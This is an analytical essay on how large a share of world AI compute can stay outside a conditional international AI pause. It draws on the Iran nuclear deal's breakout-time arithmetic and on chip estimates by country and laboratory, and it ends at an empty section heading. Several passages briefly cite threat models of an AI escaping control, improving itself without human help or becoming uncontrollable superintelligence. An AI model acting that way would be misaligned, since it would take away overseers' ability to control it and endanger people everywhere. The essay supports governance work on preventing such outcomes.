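# How much computing power can stay outside an international AI pause before the pause becomes unsafe

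## What a conditional pause is and what its first signers risk

A conditional AI pause is an agreement to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, that takes effect only when participation reaches a stated level, called the trigger. A state that signs early keeps developing AI until the trigger is reached, and then all signatories stop together. Any state or company still outside the agreement at that point is a holdout and may openly continue.

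A pause is meant to gain time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a halt that could last decades. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build AI smarter than people at everything. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wanted something milder: the option to slow down or stop for a while, so that safety research and public institutions can keep up. Neither plan works if only one party stops.

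### Why a state would sign only on condition

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a standard prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a laboratory or country that slows down alone risks losing commercially, strategically and technologically. So each keeps going, even those that would rather stop.

Appeals to conscience have done little to make AI laboratories pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all of them to stop their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

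A conditional promise is meant to address that worry. An early signer gives up nothing until participation reaches the trigger, and then it stops together with the other signers. Nearly all of its risk therefore depends on the level of the trigger, which determines how much AI development may continue elsewhere when the signer stops its own.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that conditional promises are easier to obtain than unilateral ones. A company making a conditional promise must commit to acting later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies don't usually do. Irving prefers a pause that one company begins alone and ends if nobody follows. A published percentage would reduce the ambiguity, but only as far as the parties trust the count.

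### Why compute, and how to measure it

A participation trigger can be set in compute, meaning the chips that developers use to build and run AI and the calculations those chips perform. Proposals to limit AI tend to set their limits the same way. The trigger could instead be a number of countries, but then a country with no large data centres would count as much as the United States.

Compute is a useful thing to limit partly because it tracks what a developer can do. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute means more experiments in parallel and, as AI takes over research work, more AI researchers. Chips are also physical goods that few companies can make. According to MIRI, American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips; TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them; the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines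 that the most advanced chips require; and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for AI chip memory. Signers who control this supply chain can estimate how many chips each party holds and cut off a holdout's supply, which nobody can do with ideas.

The size of a training run, the computation that produces a model, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The treaty would also require any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 at 2025 prices, to be kept in a monitored facility.

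The outside share is the percentage of the world's AI compute that holdouts have. A trigger of 80%, for example, allows an outside share of up to 20%, and a trigger of 95% allows up to 5%. Because these are proportions, the number of chips they allow depends on the world's total. If that total doubles, 5% of it is as many chips as 10% was before.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, though. MIRI concedes that holdouts could keep improving their algorithms and so need fewer chips for the same result, but it expects that a state with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. A few experienced researchers who move abroad could also have an outsized effect. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A hidden run on a signer's own chips would not count toward the share of compute outside the pause.

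A signer most wants to know how long a holdout would take to catch up. The figure usually quoted is the lag, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking measure from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

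A leader's current lead can differ a good deal from the time a follower needs to catch up once the leader stops. Part of the follower's speed comes from the leader's published, copied or leaked work, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that pair a lead of four to eight months with a catch-up time of roughly twelve months. The current lead therefore probably understates how long a halted leader would stay ahead, but on these figures the follower would still catch up in about a year.

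### What goes wrong if the trigger is too loose

The harm that governments talk about most is being overtaken. A holdout could reach the halted frontier, the best AI the signers had when they stopped, and pass it during the pause. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, with nobody enforcing it elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

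A trigger based on a percentage of compute can completely miss this harm. Parrack puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. If those two countries held all the chips in the world, the United States could meet an 80% trigger by itself while its closest rival stayed outside the pause. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read Anthropic's proposal as workable only if both countries take part. On these numbers, guaranteeing that would require a trigger that is above 90% or explicitly includes China.

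An overtaken signer can leave the agreement and start again, though this only helps if it notices in time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such agreements might end, assuming that the NATO countries and China have joined and weaker states have not. Finke suggests that a holdout with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signers would probably count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which treaty law accepts as a ground for withdrawal. Finke would set the notice period at four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

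Besides being overtaken, the first signers risk a catastrophe. An AI that escapes control, or that helps someone make a biological weapon, is dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of who is ahead, and the damage could spread beyond the holdout's borders. MIRI argues that if even one incautious project outside the agreement builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, the sacrifices of every state inside it will have been for nothing.

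The same project might have gone ahead with no agreement, but MIRI argues that this risk still counts against signing, because a partial pause stops the careful developers and lets reckless ones build superintelligence first. That argument has force if the signers really are the more careful developers and would have been careful enough. MIRI itself doubts the second condition, since it thinks no developer is on course to build superintelligence safely. On that view, an early signer loses less by stopping than the argument suggests.

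Signing also carries a financial risk. A signer keeps the AI it already has, at least under the MIRI draft, but gives up whatever the next models would have earned. If development moves elsewhere, the signer gains no safety in return. The sums are large, as Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. MIRI adds that holdout firms free of safety and monitoring costs could undercut firms in signing states, and that the undercut firms would then lobby their governments to stay out. Small countries also face the expense of helping to monitor the holdouts, which is a heavier burden for a small economy.

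These harms may come from different holdouts and at different times. Lost business begins on the first day, while being overtaken takes at least the catch-up time. A catastrophe could come sooner or later than that, depending on whether the dangerous capability lies below the halted frontier or beyond it. At almost any level of participation, signers can respond to undercutting by banning imports of holdouts' AI services, as MIRI recommends, but no trade measure compensates for a catastrophe. If a trigger is to follow from danger, it has to depend mainly on what holdouts could build and how soon, and lost revenue is a reason to estimate this correctly.

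### A trigger that nobody can meet

Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt must extend to all countries. Taken literally, this means a trigger of 100%, the highest possible.

A high trigger gives more parties a veto. Any party whose share of the world's compute is larger than the share allowed to stay outside can block the pause by not joining. For example, if four parties hold 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the compute, an 80% trigger lets either of the two largest block the pause alone, while the two smallest can block it only if both stay out. At a 95% trigger, any of the four can block it alone, so each can demand concessions in return for joining.

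While they bargain, no pause is in force, and every signer keeps building the systems that worried it enough to sign. MIRI notes that waiting also makes a later agreement harder, because better algorithms and hardware keep reducing what a rogue project needs. This is presumably why MIRI, despite its emphasis on global coverage, also holds that partial adoption can work. In its view, a coalition that controls the chip supply can start without every country and then press the rest with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage. How much computing power signers can tolerate outside the pause therefore depends partly on how far they are willing to go to coerce those who hold it.

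### Where the debate stands in late 2026

Support for being able to slow down has grown quickly inside the AI industry. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter asking the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer and blogger Willison later recorded 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

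The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one. The letter contains no thresholds. One critic, the economist Christian Catalini, asked why China would wait if the American laboratories paced themselves.

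Since then the argument has moved to how much can be done without China. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes that passage and disagrees. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary.

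The closest thing to a worked-out participation trigger applies to laboratory staff rather than chips. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal of May 2026, contains a pledge under which each signer will stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier laboratory sign. N and K have not yet been set. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the condition applies to each of them, too few signatures at any one would keep the pledge from taking effect at all. According to the proposal, even that outcome would have some use as evidence that the industry will not restrain itself.

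A reader's comment under the proposal comes closer than the pledge to deriving a condition from danger, because it starts from what those outside the pause could do. The reader took the 5-point gap on a capability index between the best model and the best model from a laboratory the reader did not trust, and divided it by the leaders' progress of 13.6 points a year. That gives a lag of between four and five months. The reader gave a range of two to five months and concluded that a year-long pause could not work without staff from xAI. The calculation is crude, and it uses the lag where it should use the catch-up time.

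Other proposals use conditions or percentages for different purposes. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, but does not say what the trigger should be. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which the pause begins when a model fails a safety test. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would let a company spend at most 15% of its own compute on making AI more capable.

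No published proposal seems to derive a trigger of 80% or 95% of the world's compute, and both figures are illustrations. An 80% trigger could let a pause begin with one large holdout still at work, while a 95% trigger would allow only small ones.

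## Deciding what holdouts must not be able to build, and for how long

Whether 5% or 20% of the world's AI compute is too much to leave outside the pause depends on what its owners must not do with it. Signers could set at least three requirements, and a holdout can meet one while violating another.

### Three possible requirements

Under a frontier requirement, no holdout may build AI as capable as the signers' best models at the time of the halt while the pause lasts. This protects the signers' lead. They can also check compliance fairly easily, because they own those models and can give a holdout's models the same tests. But the limit depends on where the signers happened to stop, not on how dangerous AI is at that level. The requirement is stricter than necessary if AI at that level is harmless, and too weak if AI well below it could already help someone make a biological weapon.

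A lead requirement is looser. It lets holdouts match or even pass the signers, provided they don't gain a lead they can use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage over other states as a separate, difficult step. A holdout one month ahead, with few chips to run its model on, might gain little from its lead. Signers who choose this requirement have to judge how big a lead matters, and Barnett and Scher list even how to measure a lead as an open question.

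A capability requirement names something dangerous that no holdout may build, however advanced the signers' own AI is. An obvious candidate is an AI that could do all the work of AI researchers, because it might improve itself faster than anyone outside could react. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a higher threshold, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An absolute threshold follows from MIRI's view, restated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. But nobody knows how far AI development is from reaching such a threshold.

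Suppose a holdout would need 12 months to reach the frontier where the signers stopped, 18 to build a lead worth having and 30 to automate AI research. In a 15-month pause, it would reach the frontier, breaking that requirement, but would not have time to break the other two. If the signers stopped with AI that was already close to doing research by itself, however, a holdout might automate AI research before it had any lead.

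The capability requirement is best suited to preventing a catastrophe, the worst harm. In practice, signers may have to use the frontier requirement instead, because they can at least locate the frontier and have already lived with AI at that level.

### How long, and with what chance of failure

Each requirement needs a length of time. The holdout must stay short of the forbidden level for the whole pause, and at the end it must still be far enough away for the signers to notice and act. If T is the time the holdout needs to reach the forbidden level, L the length of the pause and R the response time, then

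T ≥ L + R

With a response time of four months, a one-year pause requires a T of at least 16 months, and a five-year pause requires at least 64 months. The AI Futures Project estimated China's catch-up time at roughly twelve months, so even a one-year pause with China outside would violate the frontier requirement. Hardly any holdout that keeps working on AI could meet that requirement for the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind, which is one reason MIRI's plan relies on stopping holdouts rather than tolerating them.

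Signers also have to decide what chance of failure they accept, because they can only estimate T. Suppose they need 12 months, eight for the pause and four for the response. Their best estimate of T is 24 months, and they think there are about two chances in three that T is within a factor of two of that, between 12 and 48 months. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 16% chance that the holdout will finish in less than 12 months. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a best estimate of about 38 months, and lowering it to 1% would require 60. Signers who fear extinction would presumably want 1% or less, which would require a much smaller outside share.

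### How the Iran deal turned one year into a number of centrifuges

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers worked out its limits backwards from a breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators had instructions to raise the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

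Heinonen, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, sets out the basic arithmetic. Heinonen was deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that a bomb needs, and centrifuges raise that share to about 90%. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. One bomb takes about 5,000 units, and Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, supplies between 0.75 and 1 unit a year. So

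breakout time in years = 5,000 ÷ (number of centrifuges × units per centrifuge per year)

At one unit each, 9,000 centrifuges would take six to seven months. The deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium, and the formula gives 0.99 years for that number.

Stored enriched uranium shortens the time because part of the work is already done. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the effort of reaching weapons grade. The deal therefore also limited the stockpile.

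| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | about 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | about 12 months | 10 years |

Other combinations of centrifuges and uranium stockpile would also have given a breakout time of a year. Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Einhorn 2014) reported estimates that with 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran would need 12 months to break out if it held 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, and six months if it held 1,500 kg. With 2,000 IR-1s, it could have held 1,500 kg and still needed 12 to 14 months. Einhorn also suggested counting faster centrifuges by their output, much as H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale. A cap of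 3,600 units of enrichment work a year would then allow 4,000 IR-1s or 900 of the newer IR-2m machines.

Besides using formulas, US government scientists built stand-ins for Iranian facilities at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to help work out the permissible numbers, according to Business Insider's *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal*.

### How experts disputed the estimate

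Kuperman (2015), in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, accepted that the one-year breakout estimate followed from its assumptions, but he changed those assumptions. A bomb might need only 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27, which would halve the breakout time to six months. Iran could also convert a sixth of its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% back into gas and enrich it further, which would cut the time to four months. Putting stored centrifuges back to work would cut it to three, about what it was before the deal.

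Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* answers each point. In its two fastest years, Iran installed only about 5,000 and 6,000 centrifuges, so it could not quickly reinstall 13,000, and inspectors would notice if it tried. The deal's framework seemed to cap enriched uranium in every form, not just gas. A country risking war to build its first bomb would also be unlikely to economise on enriched uranium.

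The physicist David Albright, who had built a breakout model with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, took a position between them. His Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015), estimated an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a worst case of 11 to 12, which supported the government. But the estimate fell to six or seven months if Iran reinstalled its IR-2m machines first. It fell to nine or ten if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, a reduction Albright did not consider significant given the uncertainties.

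These estimates range from three to 14 months, although the experts used much the same physics. They disagreed mostly about what Iran would do once it decided to cheat: how fast it would reinstall machines, what it would do with its scraps of enriched uranium, and how small a bomb it would risk building. An estimate for an AI holdout would raise similar questions, such as whether the holdout would put all its chips into one project, and the science of AI is much less settled than the physics of bombs.

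The same limits also meant a shorter breakout time as Iran's technology improved. Levite (2021) points out in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* that nobody can erase the knowledge Iran gained after the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran International reports that by 2025 Albright estimated a breakout time of 4.5 months under limits like those of 2015, because Iran now had more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges and could reinstall them quickly. Algorithmic progress would weaken a limit on AI compute in the same way.

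The one-year target itself did not come from a model. Levite thinks that a year would have given diplomacy an adequate chance and that three months probably would not. Heinonen divides the breakout time into the time to detect a violation and the time to act on it. Inspectors would detect an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran hid the violation, laboratory tests and follow-up samples would take at least three months, leaving the world only three or four months to act under the limits Heinonen expected. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a *Washington Post* article that Heinonen wrote with two co-authors and the Bahraini research centre Derasat republished, argues that even a year might be too short. American agencies would need months to confirm the evidence, inspectors months to argue with Iran about access, and the UN Security Council months to agree on sanctions, which would then take time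 to hurt.

Einhorn concluded that the question had no definite answer. A shorter breakout time could be enough if inspectors were likely to catch a violation early and Iran expected a severe response, so the choice was a matter of political judgment. The negotiators chose a year and then calculated how many centrifuges Iran could have within that limit.

### The proposal for an AI equivalent

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one writer proposed designing an AI pause in the same way. The pause would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from there would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, rather than freezing AI at today's level or banning only what is dangerous in itself. The writer counts an AI as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself with no human help or can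 help someone carry out a biological attack.

The margin is that wide because the writer has so little confidence in the estimate. The aim is to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. If the estimate is three times too long, a three-year target still leaves one year, which would be tolerable, but a one-year target leaves only four months, which would not. With the uncertainty assumed in the earlier example, the chance that the true figure is under one year is about 6% for an estimate of three years and 16% for an estimate of two. The writer concedes that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary and supports it mainly by noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

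The writer believes that AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself, so stopping at the current frontier would not provide the target margin. The writer therefore proposes destroying some existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Stricter limits on models would allow looser limits on chips, much as with centrifuges and uranium. As an illustration, the writer suggests that a pause that keeps GPT-6 might be about as safe as one that keeps only an older, weaker model but allows twice as many chips. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, for example, the permitted level would drop.

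Signers could apply this to themselves, but they cannot delete a holdout's models. They can influence mainly a holdout's chip supply and its access to the signers' own work, so the outside share is the more important of the two controls.

### Where the analogy fails

Iran agreed to its limits, so the safety margin would have started to shrink only if it broke them, and inspectors were in its enrichment plants every day to check. A holdout in a conditional pause has agreed to nothing, so the margin starts to shrink on the first day. A holdout that begins three years from the dangerous level is one year from it after a two-year pause. A margin of two to three years that would be generous against a cheating signer could therefore be too small against an open holdout.

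AI also speeds up its own development, as the September proposal stresses. A better model helps researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half easier to enrich. Suppose a dangerous capability is five equal steps away, the first step takes ten months, and each later step takes 30% less time than the one before. All five take about 28 months. After three steps, the holdout is 60% of the way there and has under six months to go, compared with eleven if it had spread the same 28 months evenly across the steps. Signers who judge the danger by the number of steps completed would react too late.

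The proposal slightly overstates the contrast with uranium, since most of the enrichment effort also comes early and the last stage, from 20% to weapons grade, is quick. But physicists can calculate how much effort each stage of enrichment takes, which nobody can yet do for AI development.

An AI pause would also differ from the Iran deal in how much already exists at the start. The Iran deal was meant to stop a country that had no bomb from making its first. Large numbers of AI chips already exist, nobody monitors most of them, and unlike a bomb, a chip can help produce more of what the signers fear. Signers would have to begin by finding out who holds chips and how many.

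Other countries also had more time to respond to Iran than breakout time suggests, because breakout time covers only producing the uranium for a bomb. Former American officials estimated that building the weapon could take about another year, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran would also have had little reason to reveal its intentions for a single untested bomb. By contrast, a holdout that trains an AI able to automate research could use it almost at once, and one such system might be enough.

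### How a fast exit changes the requirement

If signers can leave the pause early, they only need to be sure that they can leave in time, not that the holdouts will stay behind for its whole planned length. Finke bases a four-month notice period on the fastest data-centre construction so far. The period is meant for the case where a holdout that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a site for them. Finke wants the signers to have at least enough time to stay ahead. Using the fastest construction so far is cautious, because the fastest schedule for a planned gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

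Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 72% had longer ones. The START nuclear arms treaty required six months and the Paris climate agreement requires a year, although the Biological Weapons Convention requires only three months.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years. If signers could not leave early, the nearest holdout would have to be more than 60 months from the forbidden level at the start. Now suppose they can leave, and that they need two months to detect that a holdout is getting close, four months to give notice and six months to restart their own development. They can stay in the pause until the holdout is 12 months away. A holdout with a catch-up time of 36 months, which would have ruled out a five-year pause, now allows 24 months of pause before anyone has to leave. The signers can therefore accept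 a larger outside share, though working out how much larger requires a model of catching up. In exchange, they give up certainty about how long the pause will last. With a notice period of a year instead of four months, the same holdout would allow only 16 months.

Finke's four-month figure depends on the holdouts being weak, with China already in the agreement and the holdout's data centre not yet built. A large holdout with data centres already running could skip construction, so the figure would have little basis if the trigger were loose enough to leave China outside. If no holdout had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, since such clauses have caused disputes in earlier treaties. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the other parties still do not recognise its departure.

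Leaving the pause helps with the frontier and lead requirements, because signers who resume development can defend their position. It helps much less with the capability requirement. If a holdout is about to build an AI that nobody can control, a second project racing to build the same thing makes matters worse, so the response time has to be long enough to stop the holdout through sanctions or force. A short notice period also puts signers at risk from each other. The largest signer has far more compute than most holdouts, and the others get only four months' warning if it decides to leave.

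## Counting the chips, projects and people outside the pause

The time a holdout would need to reach a forbidden level depends on how many chips it has, how many of them one project can use, how many more it can get during the pause, and who works on the project. Public estimates of chips are now fairly good, and much better than estimates of people, though people may matter less than they used to.

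### Chips by country

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and between 12 and 16 million of that was running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, though 40 or 60 million would not be surprising. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million in 2026, which fits with this estimate.

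Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% is elsewhere. Of 50 million H100-equivalents, that would be 36 million in the United States, five million in China and nine million in the rest of the world.

The figure of five million H100-equivalents for China may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about two million. Huawei, China's main chip designer, is adding less than 0.9 million in 2026, so reaching five million would require large imports or much more smuggling. There is some evidence of both. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more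 than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the mix of chips resembled OpenAI's. A range of three to five million, or 6% to 10% of the world's stock, seems safer than a single number.

The mainland's chip stock could also change quickly. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Each counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so Beijing could increase the mainland's stock by 12% to 20% just by approving the shipment.

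Many discussions of a pause still use older estimates of each country's share of computing power. For 2024, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Epoch AI also found 15% for China in May 2025, though it counted large computing clusters rather than all chips sold. China's share seems to have fallen since then because American companies bought so many chips, not because China lost any. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects the share to return to about 15% by 2031.

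Signers also have to choose between counting chips by location and counting them by owner. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, and some of their data centres are abroad. Location probably matters more for a pause, because a government outside the agreement could seize an American company's data centre on its territory. But companies can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely, which complicates counting by location.

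### Chips by company

Individual projects, rather than countries, train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, each of five leading American laboratories was using in December 2025. The shares below are those estimates divided by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then running.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of world compute |
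|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The rule of thumb that a leading laboratory has 5% to 15% of the world's compute was about right at the end of 2025. The five leading laboratories together probably had less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and much else.

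The largest laboratories' shares of the world's compute are rising. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's total tripled. If that happened, OpenAI would now have about 15% to 20% and Anthropic 10% to 13%. The AI Futures Project expected the leading American laboratory to have 15% to 20% in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI also gives a hypothetical example in which two companies start with 20% between them and keep growing a third faster than the world. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

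A 90% trigger could therefore leave as large a share of the world's compute outside the pause as Anthropic or Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025. Those laboratories would stop if the United States joined, but a holdout could have just as much compute. Ten percent of the world's total is now about five million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what OpenAI was using a year earlier.

Even that comparison understates what a holdout could do, because OpenAI was also serving around a billion users. Only about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, which would be somewhat under 900,000 H100-equivalents if the same split held at the end of the year. A holdout with no customers could match OpenAI's research and training compute with about half as many chips as OpenAI had.

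### How much one project can pool

Against this, no holdout is likely to put all its chips into a single project. The relevant amount is

largest project's compute = world total × outside share × fraction pooled

The fraction of a country's compute that is pooled can be quite small. OpenAI, the largest user in the United States, was using about 15% of American compute at the end of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute when China had 15%, which is about a fifteenth of China's total. Governments can raise this fraction. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins to concentrate its chips in 2026 and brings two thirds of them into one national project, while American chips remain divided among competing companies.

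With a world total of 50 million H100-equivalents, and all the outside compute in one country, the largest project outside could have the following amounts:

| Trigger | Compute outside | 15% pooled | Two thirds pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 million | 1.5 million | 6.7 million |
| 90% | 5 million | 0.8 million | 3.3 million |
| 95% | 2.5 million | 0.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 99% | 0.5 million | 0.08 million | 0.3 million |

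At a 95% trigger, a determined national project could have about as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Without pooling, the largest project would have less than a quarter as many, which is a bigger difference than that between an 80% and a 90% trigger. Signers would therefore want to know how many holdouts there are and whether they cooperate. Ten countries with half a million H100-equivalents each are much less dangerous than one country with five million, unless the ten work together.

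Pooling chips is also slower in practice than in theory, because they are in different places, belong to different owners and are often already in use. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

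Horinger is about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. It contains around 2% of China's AI compute, so a national project with two thirds of the country's chips would need to combine the equivalent of 25 to 40 such sites. Spreading the chips across so many sites would seriously hinder one enormous training run, in which all the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would hinder research much less, because thousands of smaller experiments can run in different places.

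H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance. Huawei's chips fall further short of theirs than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, though they could use domestic ones at a higher cost. A cautious signer would subtract little from its estimate of a holdout's computing power for this, since a holdout with no other chips would have a strong reason to fix the software.

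### Holdouts that make chips and holdouts that import them

A holdout's stock of chips can grow after the first day of the pause. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Whether a holdout can keep adding chips depends on where it gets them.

Almost every country would have to import AI chips, so a country in Europe, the Gulf or South America that stayed outside the pause could add little computing power if Taiwan and the United States stopped supplying it.

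China is the main exception, but only a partial one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Many of those chips contain foreign parts. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of the chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that China can also produce. The rest depend on smuggled memory and on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

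Huawei might make about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Estimates for later years vary widely. If Chinese memory makers expand as fast as the most optimistic forecasts, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make significant numbers of chips on its own in the early 2030s if export controls stay as leaky as they are now, but not until the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to equipment and components.

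Horinger shows the effect of these constraints. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. China has plenty of places to put more chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. That is more than 40% of the US capacity, but China has at most about a seventh as much AI compute. If it suddenly obtained a large supply of chips, it could probably install many of them fairly soon.

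### What a ban on chip sales would do

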